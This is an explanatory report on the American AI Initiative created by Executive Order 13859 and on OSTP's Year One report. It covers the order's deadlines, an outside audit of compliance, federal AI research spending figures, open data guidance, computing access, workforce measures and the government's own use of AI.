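# The American AI Initiative: Year One Annual Report (February 2020)

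## What the order required and what the report is

The American AI Initiative is a United States federal strategy for keeping the country ahead in artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump launched it on February 11, 2019 by signing *Executive Order 13859* (2019), "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order gave federal agencies tasks in research funding, government data and computers, regulation, technical standards and workforce training. A year later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, published a progress report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative: Year One Annual Report* (2020).

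The Initiative grew out of a White House summit on May 10, 2018, at which more than 100 officials, academics and executives discussed research, jobs and regulatory barriers. The order followed nine months later. Its premise was that the United States already led the world in AI and that keeping that lead would take a coordinated federal effort.

### What an executive order can do

The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, defines an executive order as a rule or order that a president issues to the executive branch and that has the force of law. An order binds agencies but cannot give them money, because only Congress appropriates funds. Under Section 10 of this order, agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The same section rules out any right enforceable in court, so a company or citizen who thought an agency had missed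 a deadline could not use the order to sue. Pressure to comply had to come from inside the government, chiefly from the president, OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and issues instructions to agencies.

Much of the order's wording is also loose. Heads of agencies that fund research "shall consider" AI a research priority, as appropriate to their missions, and shall budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". The order sets no sum or percentage, so an agency could comply fully without changing anything an outsider would notice. Section 9 oddly defines "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investments in AI, and then lists kinds of investment, from core techniques to data sets and standards. A budget officer could use the list to decide roughly what to count, but it doesn't explain what makes a piece of software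 AI.

Other parts are much firmer, with a named official, a named document and a date.

### Principles, objectives and deadlines

The order opens with five principles. The United States must drive technological breakthroughs; develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and deploying AI safely; train workers; foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy; and promote an international environment open to American AI companies while keeping critical technology away from rival states.

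Six objectives turn these into work for agencies:

1. Sustain investment in AI research and development.
2. Widen access to federal data, models and computing resources.
3. Reduce barriers to the use of AI.
4. Ensure that technical standards limit vulnerability to attack and reflect federal priorities, and develop international standards to match.
5. Train AI researchers and users, federal workers included.
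6. Develop and carry out an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI against competitors and adversaries.

Nine tasks had deadlines that ran from the day of signing.

| Due date | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 (90 days) | OMB | Publish a notice asking the public which federal data and models need better access or quality |
| May 12, 2019 | OMB and the Select Committee on AI | Investigate what limits access to those data and models, or their quality |
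| May 12, 2019 | Select Committee on AI | Send recommendations on AI education and the workforce to the government's committee on science education |
| June 11, 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code |
| June 11, 2019 | National security adviser, with OSTP | Give the president the action plan to protect the US advantage |
| August 10, 2019 (180 days) | Agencies | Consider how to improve the data that AI researchers want most |
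| August 10, 2019 | Select Committee on AI | Report to the president on cloud computing for federally funded AI research |
| August 10, 2019 | OMB | Issue a memorandum to agencies on regulating AI |
| August 10, 2019 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Issue a plan for federal work on AI technical standards |

Regulatory agencies also had to submit plans for following OMB's memorandum within 180 days of its date. If OMB had issued the memorandum on time, the plans would have been due on February 6, 2020, before OSTP's report came out. But OMB had published only a draft by then, so the 180-day period had not begun.

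Each year, within 90 days of Congress passing their funding, research agencies must identify the programs to which the AI priority applies and estimate what they will spend on each. They send the figures to OMB and OSTP through NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on networking and information technology. Agencies that give educational grants must also tell the Select Committee's co-chairs each year how they plan to favor AI in existing fellowship and service programs.

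### The Select Committee on AI

The White House chartered the Select Committee in May 2018, so it is older than the Initiative it coordinates. It sits under the National Science and Technology Council, a Cabinet-level body through which the president coordinates science policy. OSTP described the committee's members as the heads of the departments and agencies mainly responsible for federal AI research. Two bodies support the committee. A subcommittee on machine learning and AI carries out its decisions and maintains the national research plan, and a working group of program managers and technical experts shares knowledge across agencies and compiles the spending figures.

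The committee's co-chairs also decide which agencies are "implementing agencies", and several of the order's duties apply only to those. The order doesn't list them, so an outsider checking the results first has to find out which agencies had those duties.

### The report

OSTP released the report on February 26, 2020. The introduction and six chapters take up 25 of its 29 numbered pages, and the rest contain endnotes, abbreviations and a copyright notice. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, signed the opening letter. A one-page timeline lists White House actions on the left and agency actions on the right.

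The order does not require an annual report. OSTP was therefore free to choose what to cover and how, and the report's six chapters do not match the order's six objectives. Research investment, data and computing, and training each have a chapter. Technical standards, a separate objective in the order, are covered in the second half of a chapter on removing barriers. OSTP also added a chapter on international engagement, which is one of the order's principles but not an objective, and another on the government's own use of AI. The order addresses government use only briefly. It mentions training federal workers and directs the Select Committee to advise another council on modernizing federal technology.

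The report leaves out one thing the order required, the action plan to protect the US advantage. No chapter covers the plan or mentions in its text that one was due. This may be because the order allowed the plan to be classified in full or in part, but OSTP could have said that the president had received a plan without disclosing its contents. The international chapter opens by quoting the order's principle on open markets for American AI, but the quotation stops just before the clause about keeping critical technology from adversaries. The executive summary does refer to "protecting our technological advantage".

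OSTP measured progress mainly by documents issued, meetings held and money requested. The letter from Kratsios and Parker is typical. It lists five achievements: calling for record research funding, leading work on an international statement of AI principles, issuing a strategy on technical standards, publishing government-wide figures for non-defense AI research, and releasing an "AI regulatory document". The first is a budget request and the other four are documents. The regulatory document was a draft, open for public comment. The press notice, preserved in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020), is more careful, stating that the administration "proposed" a framework.

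The chapters follow the same pattern. They give attendance at two summits (over 100 people in 2018, over 175 in 2019), a total of $973.5 million for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020, and pledges by more than 400 companies to create over fourteen million training opportunities. Where no document existed yet, OSTP tended to write that agencies "are exploring" or "are identifying" something. The report does describe some concrete activities, such as the Department of Energy opening its supercomputers to cancer research. But OSTP gave no count of researchers who gained access to data or computing time because of the order, and no measure of whether any government service improved. Of the 63 endnotes, 59 link to US government pages. The other four link to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and an archive of G7 documents.

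Most of what the order required in its first year was documents, so OSTP could reasonably show compliance by listing them. The list would have shown this far better with due dates, but the report has no table of deadlines met and missed. For example, OMB's public notice on data was due on May 12, 2019. OSTP reported that it appeared in July but did not mention that this was late. The section on cloud computing omits the Select Committee's report to the president, which was due by August 10 and also came late.

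The "first-year" report also includes federal actions on AI or training that did not result from the American AI Initiative. Its timeline lists the May 2018 summit and a July 2018 memorandum on research budgets, both of which predate the order. It also lists the Defense Department's AI strategy, which the department published the day after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to have prompted it. The boxes in the chapters go back further, to a June 2017 order on apprenticeships and the Food and Drug Administration's April 2018 approval of an AI device that detects diabetic eye disease.

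### The Stanford audit

The main outside check came almost three years later, on December 20, 2022, when Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho. They examined this order alongside a later order on the government's own use of AI and a 2020 statute, the AI in Government Act. They broke each text into separate requirements, searched public sources for evidence on them, and coded each one as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Their cut-off was November 23, 2022.

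For Executive Order 13859 they identified 23 requirements. They found 9 implemented and 1 not implemented, and could not determine the status of the other 13. (The publication gives inconsistent percentages for the three texts combined, so the counts for this order are the safer figures.)

Nearly four years after the signing, outsiders could confirm that 39% of the order's requirements had been met. If agencies also met every requirement marked "unknown", the true figure is 22 of 23, or 96%. The range is wide because the audit used only public sources, and much of the output the order requires goes where the public cannot see it. Research agencies report to OMB and OSTP. The cloud computing report went to the president, as did the action plan, which could be secret. One would expect an outside search to leave tasks like these "unknown" whether or not anyone did them. The 39% figure is therefore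 a criticism of the Initiative's transparency more than of its delivery.

Two of the audit's coding rules affect any comparison with OSTP's report. Each requirement counts equally, so a single Federal Register notice has the same weight as a standing duty on many agencies. A requirement also counts as implemented even if it was met late. The tally therefore cannot show how many tasks agencies had finished by February 2020 or how many they finished on time.

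### Later annual reports and the order's legal status

The title "Year One" suggests a series, and *Takeaways from new White House annual report on AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the document OSTP's "inaugural report" on AI. No second annual report on the Initiative has been found, though no source says outright that OSTP never wrote one. Congress may have made a second report redundant by passing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The Act has its own annual reporting requirement, starting with fiscal year 2022, according to the text at Justia, a legal publisher. The closest later document is the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), which covers AI research, not the Initiative as a whole.

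The Act also changed how the federal government coordinates its AI work. The White House announced that it was setting up a National AI Initiative Office as the new hub, and that it would expand the Select Committee and make it permanent. Parker and Gianchandani (2021), in *Natl AI Research Resource Task Force*, date the office's launch to January 2021.

It is less clear whether the order is still in force in 2026. Executive orders do not lapse when a president leaves office, and this one has no end date, so it stands unless a later president revoked or replaced it. The notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* record that Trump revoked two of Joe Biden's AI orders in 2025. In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump described the January 2025 revocation as aimed at "my predecessor's" policy, which does not suggest any change to his own earlier order. GAO's *Artificial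 Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the review went back as far as the first Trump administration's executive order on AI, but Trump signed two such orders in that term and FedScoop could have meant either.

This evidence suggests that the order is still in force but doesn't settle the question. The official record is the Federal Register's table of Trump's orders, to which the National Archives' *Administration of Donald J. Trump (2017-2021)* directs readers. The White House listed five lines of effort that the 2020 Act wrote into law, and these would remain law even if the order were revoked: research investment, computing and data, technical standards, the workforce and work with allies. OMB's guidance on regulating AI is not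 on the White House's list.

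## Federal spending on AI research

Sustained investment in AI research is the order's first objective and the subject of the report's first chapter. Since the order provided no funding, the Initiative could only influence what agencies asked Congress for and how they reported their spending.

### How AI research gets its money

Each year OMB and OSTP send agencies a memo listing the research areas the president wants them to favor. Under Trump these memos consistently listed AI. Agencies use the memo to draw up their budgets, and the president sends Congress a combined request. Congress then appropriates the money, often departing from the request. Agencies then work out how much of their budget goes to AI research and send the figures to NITRD.

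Congress mostly funds agencies and programs, with no budget line for AI as a whole, so a government-wide total exists only if agencies add up their AI spending. NITRD published the first agency-by-agency total in September 2019, for fiscal year 2020. Each year eventually has three figures: the president's request, the enacted figure that agencies estimate after Congress passes their budgets, and the actual figure. For FY2020, the actual figure was almost 50% higher than the request.

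To produce these totals, NITRD worked with agencies to add an AI category to its existing categories of computing research, such as robotics and cybersecurity. The new category covers programs mainly about AI, such as those on machine learning or general methods for machine vision. A robotics program stays under robotics, but the agency also reports how much of it is AI work, and NITRD adds that amount to the AI total. The FY2021 request included $912 million for programs mainly about AI and $590.5 million for AI work inside other programs, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*.

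That second amount, 39% of the total, depends on judgment, since two agencies could reasonably disagree about how much of a robotics program is AI. NITRD also warned that its AI figures can be compared only with each other, because it had only just defined their scope.

The early totals leave out defense and classified work. NITRD's budget supplement covers unclassified research, and the Defense Department's direct spending on AI was "not publicly available", according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). The department reported some AI work under other categories, but the non-defense totals exclude that too. The defense figures NITRD later published came to about $656 million for FY2021, or 27% of the combined total.

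### The figures in the report

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gave the FY2020 total as $973.5 million of federal "investments", but this was a budget request. AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020), a reprint of an OSTP release from that August, calls it a "budget proposal" and gives the enacted figure as $1.118 billion. OSTP was wrong to call the request "investments", but the error did not make the administration look better, because Congress had provided more than the request.

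For FY2021 the report highlights three requests:

- Over $850 million for AI at the National Science Foundation (NSF), more than 70% above the previous year's budget.
- An extra $54 million for core AI research at the Energy Department's Office of Science.
- An extra $50 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study chronic diseases with AI.

The Energy Department's Office of Science spent $19.2 million on programs mainly about AI in FY2020 and $83.9 million in FY2021, a bigger rise than the president had requested. NSF fell well short of the $850 million requested for it, with NITRD recording $673.6 million in FY2021. The two figures may differ in scope, because NSF also funds AI education that NITRD does not count, but that funding was only about $74 million in the FY2022 supplement. NIH's reported AI spending rose by about $200 million, though the reasons may have little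 to do with the request.

### The doubling pledge

OSTP wrote that the president's FY2021 budget was on a path to double non-defense spending on AI research by FY2022. The baseline in the August release is the $973.5 million request for FY2020, so the target was $1,947 million. The FY2021 request of $1,502.5 million would have achieved a little over half of the planned increase in the first of two years.

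NITRD put that request 34.4% above the enacted figure for FY2020. This implies an enacted figure of about $1,118 million ($1,502.5 million divided by 1.344), which matches OSTP's release. Congress had therefore provided 15% more than the baseline before the president made the pledge.

The later supplements fill in most of the series. All figures here are for non-defense AI research, in millions of dollars.

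| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 | 1,118 | 1,426.0 |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | 1,753.7 |
| 2022 | 1,670.2 | 1,728.2 | Headline total includes defense |

The government missed the target, as the enacted FY2022 budget was 78% above the baseline, $219 million short of double. Joe Biden was president by then, and his administration's request for that year had also been too low to meet the target. The baseline was also low, which made the increase look larger. The enacted FY2022 budget was 55% above the enacted FY2020 budget and only 21% above what agencies actually spent in FY2020.

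Actual spending in FY2022 is harder to judge. NITRD reported $2,914.1 million, three times the baseline of $973.5 million, but the two figures aren't comparable because NITRD had begun to include the Defense Department. The enacted figure on the wider definition had been $2,550.3 million, so the total grew by about $364 million between the two counts. If at least 60% of that growth was outside defense, actual non-defense spending reached $1,947 million. The government may therefore have kept the pledge on this measure, but the combined totals don't show how much of the growth was outside defense.

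The FY2020 figure rose by $308 million between the enacted and actual counts, and the FY2021 figure by $219 million. These increases deserve some suspicion because new appropriations can't explain them. Congress had already passed both years' budgets, and NITRD lists emergency pandemic money separately. Agencies either moved existing money into AI or counted more of their existing work as AI.

The clearest case is NIH, whose AI figure for FY2021 rose by $191.7 million, from $333.6 million enacted to $525.3 million actual. Over the same revision, the total for all computing research that NIH reports to NITRD, including AI, rose by only $146.3 million. At least $45 million of the AI increase must therefore have come from work that NIH had first reported under other categories, or from money it shifted from other computing research. The notes to the tables do not explain the change.

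### The dispute over the FY2021 budget

The budget that favored AI also proposed to cut total federal research and development by about $13.8 billion, or 9%. The proposed increase for AI over the FY2020 enacted level was about $385 million, so the cut was some 36 times as large. AI would still have received only about 1% of federal research money. (The total includes defense and the AI figure does not, so the real share was somewhat higher.)

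The president also proposed cutting computing research as a whole, requesting $6.5 billion for everything NITRD tracks, down from the $7.1 billion agencies spent in FY2020. Congress instead provided about $7.2 billion.

The administration argued that a budget has to set priorities, and that AI belonged near the top of them even when the total was shrinking. OSTP argued that the federal government "cannot — and should not — be the primary driver" of American innovation. Companies were already paying to turn AI research into products, so OSTP said federal money should go to problems they were unlikely to solve, such as those with no near-term market, those specific to an agency's mission, and those whose solutions would benefit society but earn nobody a profit. It added that the quality and impact of research perhaps mattered more than the dollar total.

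This is a reasonable argument for prioritizing AI over other fields, but a much weaker one for cutting related fields. By NITRD's count, nearly two-fifths of the AI request was for work inside programs mainly about something else, so cutting robotics or data research can easily cut AI research too. OSTP also traced modern machine learning to federal projects going back decades. If that is right, the government has good reason to keep funding research whose use is not yet obvious, much of which will not be labeled as AI.

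### The 2019 research plan

The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* describes what federal research money should go toward. The National Science and Technology Council released it in June 2019 to replace a plan from 2016. The Select Committee on AI had asked the public for comments, and these supported the seven original strategies but called for more attention to work with the private sector. The council kept the seven and added an eighth, on partnerships:

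1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data sets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what AI research workforce the country needs.
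8. Expand partnerships between government, universities, industry and international allies.

Under the plan, each agency sets its own research agenda to suit its mission and budget, and the agencies coordinate so that the whole portfolio fits the plan. NITRD's tables sort spending by agency and technical area, so they don't show how much went to any one of the plan's strategies, such as safety and security.

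OSTP discussed safety research mainly as a way to earn public trust. It acknowledged that many existing AI systems were not transparent and lacked reasonable guarantees of safety, security and robustness, which it attributed to unsolved technical problems. It prioritized explainability, meaning methods that help people understand why a system produced a particular output, and better ways to test AI systems. These included verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does the job its users need).

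OSTP also wanted researchers to better understand whether training data is accurate, where it came from and whether it suits the application. It cited work by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on systems that need far less data, and on systems that can reason about context and explain their actions. The Energy Department was working with universities and companies on AI that detects and responds to cyberattacks on the power grid.

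The $973.5 million excludes DARPA's part of this work because it is defense research. DARPA spent $412 million on AI in FY2021. The chapter describes the purpose of these programs but does not report how well any method worked. OSTP left examples of results to a separate progress report, which the White House issued in November 2019.

### The National AI Research Institutes

The most visible new program was the National AI Research Institutes, which NSF leads. Each institute brings together researchers from universities, industry, government and nonprofits to work on one theme, and trains new researchers. The report came out before NSF had made the first awards, so it describes only the plans for the institutes.

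Seven AI research institutes started in 2020 and eleven more in 2021. NSF funded five of the first seven, which worked on physics, molecular design, AI in classrooms, weather and climate, and the foundations of machine learning. The Department of Agriculture funded the other two, on farming and food systems. The program included a theme on trustworthy AI, as OSTP had promised, but that theme produced only one institute in these two rounds, the one on weather and climate.

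OSTP had said NSF would create more institutes with the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. By December 2021 Agriculture was funding four institutes and Homeland Security was contributing small sums to three. Transportation had committed money but not yet assigned it to an institute. Veterans Affairs appears in the accounts only as having its own AI institute.

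The institutes received $33.6 million in FY2020, about 2% of spending on non-defense AI research. NITRD recorded $118.5 million for them in FY2023, but the enacted figure for FY2024 was $69 million and the request for FY2025 was $72.3 million.

### Spending and priorities up to 2026

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 turned much of this into law. It requires consistent reports on AI research spending, including spending on the institutes, and names NSF as the institutes' lead agency.

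Actual spending, including defense, rose from $2.41 billion in FY2021 to $3.12 billion in FY2023. Congress enacted $2.98 billion for FY2024, and Biden requested $3.32 billion for FY2025. Trump requested $2.8 billion for FY2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026).

Programs mainly about AI would fall by 22% under that request, from an estimated $2,357 million in FY2025 to $1,834 million. NSF's part would fall by a quarter, to $412 million. Computing research as a whole would fall by a third, so AI would again do better than the fields around it. In the FY2021 request, however, the president had proposed more money for AI and less for other research.

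Briefly's *AI and quantum science take centre stage under Trump*, a summary of a news article, describes the same NSF request as a 3% increase in AI funding. The most likely explanation for the difference from NITRD's figure is that NSF's agency-wide account of AI, published in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of its budget request, covers more than NITRD's category of programs mainly about AI.

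Congress has since rejected much of the wider cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* examined five large research agencies and found that Congress gave each of them more for FY2026 than the president had requested. NSF received 124% more than the request, but 3% less than in FY2025. The $2.8 billion is therefore probably a poor guide to what agencies will spend on AI, though the council's supplement, published in May 2026, has no enacted AI figure for FY2026.

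AI is first on the administration's current list of research priorities. The council names six areas for federal AI research: next-generation methods, collaboration between people and AI, security and resilience, data and test environments, standards and evaluation, and partnerships. These overlap heavily with the 2019 strategies, and the council still presents federal research as a complement to industry-funded research. Ethical, legal and social effects no longer have their own heading, and workforce research is now mostly in NITRD's education category. Explainability is still covered under security and resilience, where agencies are to make AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer.

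## Government data, computers, training and services

Research money depended on Congress, but agencies already had data, supercomputers, fellowship programs and public services. The order directed them to use these resources to advance AI. Much of this needed no new appropriation, but there were still costs, such as cleaning and documenting datasets before outsiders could use them. The order required agencies to identify such costs.

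### Opening up government data

Most modern AI systems learn from large datasets, and the government holds many that a company would struggle to recreate, such as decades of weather observations. The order directed every agency to look for ways to share more data and models with outside researchers. Agencies also had to improve their data inventories and use researchers' feedback to decide what to fix first.

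These steps had to happen in order. OMB would ask researchers what they needed and update its guidance on inventories, and agencies would then consider improvements by August 10, 2019. OMB published its request on July 10, two months late, when the June deadline for the inventory guidance had already passed. That left agencies one month to receive the answers and act on them.

The request drew 28 responses, which is few for a question put to the whole American AI field. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) mentioned the request but not the number of responses, and named no dataset that anyone had asked for. It listed practical barriers such as awkward formats, poor quality, large size, and data that outsiders could not find or use. Other barriers concerned privacy, security, intellectual property and uncertainty about where data came from. OSTP did not say which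 barriers the public had named and which ones agencies already knew about.

OSTP wrote that "many efforts" were under way to act on the responses, but gave only one example, a federal highway safety dataset. Researchers had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers with cameras and sensors in their cars. The recordings could help engineers build software that predicts what drivers will do, but they also show drivers' faces and the routes they took home. Removing names would not keep drivers anonymous, because anyone could match a route to an address. NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were working on privacy techniques that would let researchers use the data remotely. OSTP did not report that anyone had yet gained access this way.

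### The inventory guidance

The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law four weeks before Trump signed the order, also gave OMB a reason to write new guidance on inventories. The Act requires agencies to list all their data and make it open by default, and it gave OMB until July 2019 to explain how to do the inventories. GAO later marked that requirement as not met.

OMB circulated a draft of the guidance to agencies in September 2020. *Open Data* (2021), by Congress's auditor GAO, found that OMB still had not issued the guidance, and in late 2022 the Stanford audit could not confirm that a final version existed. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, GAO attributed the delay to the change of administration and the pandemic. Those can explain only part of the delay, because OMB missed the legal deadline about six months before the pandemic reached the United States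 and eighteen months before Joe Biden took office.

The Office of Management and Budget issued *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. This guidance replaced the 2013 open data memo that the order had cited. It is the closest thing to the update that the order called for by June 2019, and it came more than five and a half years late. It covers only data, although the order had also called for guidance on source code inventories.

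Under the 2025 guidance, agencies must list every dataset they hold, except those on national security systems, and add new ones within 90 days. Each entry describes the dataset, names and defines its variables, and indicates whether the public may access it. The variables are probably the most useful part for AI researchers, who can use them to judge whether a dataset is worth requesting. Data.gov, the government's public catalog, automatically collects the entries, including those for datasets that agencies may never release, so outsiders can at least learn that these datasets exist.

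Agencies must also check for what OMB calls the "mosaic effect", in which data that looks harmless identifies someone when combined with other information, as could happen with the highway recordings.

OMB's guidance gives agencies ten criteria for choosing which public data to review first, one of which is the data's use in developing or testing AI. Agencies may apply any one or more of the ten, so they can comply without giving AI any priority. The earlier executive order was stricter because it required agencies to set priorities based on what AI researchers asked for.

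The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out further limits in *Data.gov* (2026). The Act defines a "data asset" broadly, but OMB narrowed the term to data with some structure, such as tables or an organized database of images. An agency could therefore leave a large collection of ordinary documents off its list. This gap is odd in a policy meant partly to help AI, since language models learn mostly from ordinary text. Agencies also have wide discretion over what counts as structured enough.

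Data.gov mostly links to data on agencies' own websites rather than storing it. The Congressional Research Service asked in *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) whether data could disappear from public view when those websites change.

It is also hard to tell who uses the data. The Act requires agencies to publish information on use by outsiders, but in 2021 none of the four agencies GAO examined fully did so. By May 2026 GAO had closed seven of its ten recommendations, including the one for OMB to issue guidance on open data. Two of the remaining three concern information on the use of data from the State Department and AmeriCorps, the national service agency. State planned to start publishing this information by September 2027.

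### Supercomputers and the cloud

Agencies ration supercomputer time among competing projects. The White House told the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, along with NASA and NSF, to give AI projects priority. They could do this by assigning AI projects more of the time they allocate at their discretion or hold in reserve. Because this adds no machines, the extra time for AI comes from other research.

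OSTP reported that agencies were "prioritizing" AI in this way, but gave no figures for the computing time AI projects received before or after the order. Its main example was a partnership between the Energy Department and the National Cancer Institute that used some of the world's largest supercomputers to build AI for cancer research. The partnership's work has included predicting how tumors respond to drugs and extracting information from pathology reports. This is a substantial use of federal computers, but it began in 2016, before the order, so it is poor evidence that the order changed anything.

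OSTP also described hardware research here, such as a joint NSF and DARPA program on energy-efficient hardware that can learn from a continuous stream of data. Such work may lead to better computers, but it does not give researchers more time on existing ones.

Cloud computing, in which users rent computing power over the internet, is another way to help researchers who have no large machine of their own. OSTP gave two examples:

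- NSF funded CloudBank, a service for academic computer scientists. It takes over much of the work of choosing a provider, opening accounts and keeping track of bills.
- NIH worked with commercial providers through its STRIDES program, so that researchers could analyze NIH data in the cloud without first downloading it.

NIH started STRIDES in 2018, before the order, and NSF made its award for CloudBank in 2019, after it. Neither program was only for AI.

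The Select Committee issued its recommendations on cloud access for federally funded AI research at the end of 2020, about 16 months late. It proposed pilot projects, training for researchers, and shared good practice on logging in and working across providers. These steps were sensible, but the committee did not settle who would pay for the computing.

### The National AI Research Resource

OSTP wrote of "democratizing access" to powerful computing, and Congress soon took up the idea on a larger scale. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers computing power, data and technical help. Lynne Parker, who had co-signed the opening letter of OSTP's report, became one of the task force's first co-chairs.

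The task force published its final plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF began a pilot a year later, and other agencies and private companies contributed computing time and other resources. In 2025 NSF invited proposals for an operations center to run a longer-term version. The resource was still a pilot at the start of 2026, nearly seven years after the order.

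Meanwhile, universities had fallen far behind industry. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, estimated that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities and produced models 50 times larger. They concluded that no university in the world could build an AI system to match industry's best. Even the full $2.6 billion would not have closed the gap, but it could have greatly helped researchers who test existing models or apply AI to science, because much of that work needs far less computing power than training a leading model.

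### Fellowships and worker training

The order directed agencies that give educational grants to treat AI as a priority within their existing fellowship and service programs. These range from high school programs to awards for young professors, and include scholarships that students repay by working for the government. The order created no new fellowships, so giving more to AI students could mean giving less to others.

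OSTP responded with a long list of programs at eight agencies that supported students or early-career researchers in AI. The list includes NSF's graduate fellowships and, with a less obvious link to AI, a fellowship in fish populations and marine economics. Marine scientists may well use machine learning, but OSTP did not report how many fellows in any program worked on AI or whether that number had risen.

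The rest of its evidence on the workforce was mostly older than the order.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Executive order on industry-recognized apprenticeships, with a task force to expand apprenticeship |
| September 2017 | Presidential memo on science and computing education, with $200 million in federal grants and $300 million promised by industry |
| July 2018 | Executive order creating the National Council for the American Worker, through which companies signed a training pledge |
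| December 2018 | Five-year federal plan for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) |
| February 2020 | Date of the pledge count: over 400 companies, more than fourteen million training opportunities |

All four government measures predate the order. Only the pledge count is more recent, but the pledge covered education and training in general, so a company could meet it with training unrelated to AI, such as welding. OSTP also counted the opportunities companies had promised rather than the people they had trained.

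OSTP did not mention the AI education recommendations that the Select Committee had to send by May 12, 2019. It reported only that the committee was advising the National Council for the American Worker, a separate duty in the order with no deadline.

### Citizens and foreign-born researchers

The order required fellowship and service programs that favored AI to also give preference to American citizens, as far as the law allowed. OSTP repeated this rule and warned of a growing shortage of AI talent at every level, but it did not discuss immigration, the other obvious way to get more AI researchers.

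Critics had noticed this gap in the order itself. Oren Etzioni, then head of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *Wired* in February 2019 that the country needed a special visa program for AI students and experts. Part of the argument is that visas work faster than education. Taking a researcher from high school to a doctorate requires many years, while a visa can bring in someone who is already trained or keep a foreign student who has just graduated from an American university.

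There is also a reasonable case for the preference. Many federal jobs require citizenship, especially those that need a security clearance, so a scholarship tied to government service makes most sense for people who can take those jobs. Training citizens also makes the country less dependent on people who may leave or lose their visas. The rule probably changed less than it seems to, because some major programs, including NSF's graduate fellowships, already excluded students on temporary visas.

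A government can favor citizens for fellowships and still admit more foreign researchers, and the order did not prevent OSTP from discussing both. OSTP left out immigration, so it described a shortage but assessed only the slower way of fixing it.

Trump took up training policy again in his second term. In April 2025 he signed an order on AI education for young people, which set up a White House task force and a national student competition and told agencies to favor AI in some existing grants for teacher training. Another order that month set a goal of more than one million new apprentices a year. Companies again signed a White House pledge, this time to provide AI education resources to schools. In February 2026 the Labor Department published a framework for what basic AI training should cover. The methods are much the same as in 2017 and 2018, but more of the measures are specifically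 about AI.

### AI in the government's own work

The last chapter of OSTP's report covers agencies' own use of AI. Some agencies already used it, for example, to process grant applications, improve nautical charts and predict when equipment would need maintenance. To spread such uses, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying and property, had launched an AI Center of Excellence. The center's staff help other agencies find tasks that suit AI, choose methods and put systems into use.

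GSA was also piloting a tool to check whether agencies' contract solicitations, the documents that invite companies to bid, complied with federal rules. Staff found these checks slow because contracting practices vary between agencies. OSTP wrote that such a tool "could" do them automatically, but gave no error rate and no estimate of the time saved. Both figures are needed to judge the tool, because wrongly clearing a solicitation may do more harm than checking it slowly by hand.

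The chapter ended with a promise that the government would develop a "governance approach" to its own use of AI. Trump followed this up on December 3, 2020 with Executive Order 13960. It sets out nine principles, under which federal AI must, among other things, be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. It also requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, a requirement Congress later wrote into law. The AI in Government Act, enacted the same month as the order, gave GSA's center a basis in statute.

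Agencies were slow to comply. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for inventories at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had published none. Some of these agencies demonstrably used machine learning, though others may have had no AI to report. The researchers blamed a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, as well as vague rules about which agencies and software the order covered. They cited an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60% into industry. According to OSTP's report, agencies were still "exploring" how to hire and train such people.

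OMB issued detailed rules for agencies' use of AI in March 2024 and replaced them in April 2025 with memo M-25-21. Agencies must still publish AI inventories every year. The memo also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterward. They must also offer human review and a way to appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them unless they have a waiver or an extension.

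The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that such rules affect whether people trust government AI. For example, it says patients on Medicare, the health insurance program mainly for older Americans, could quickly lose confidence if AI seemed to put saving money ahead of care.

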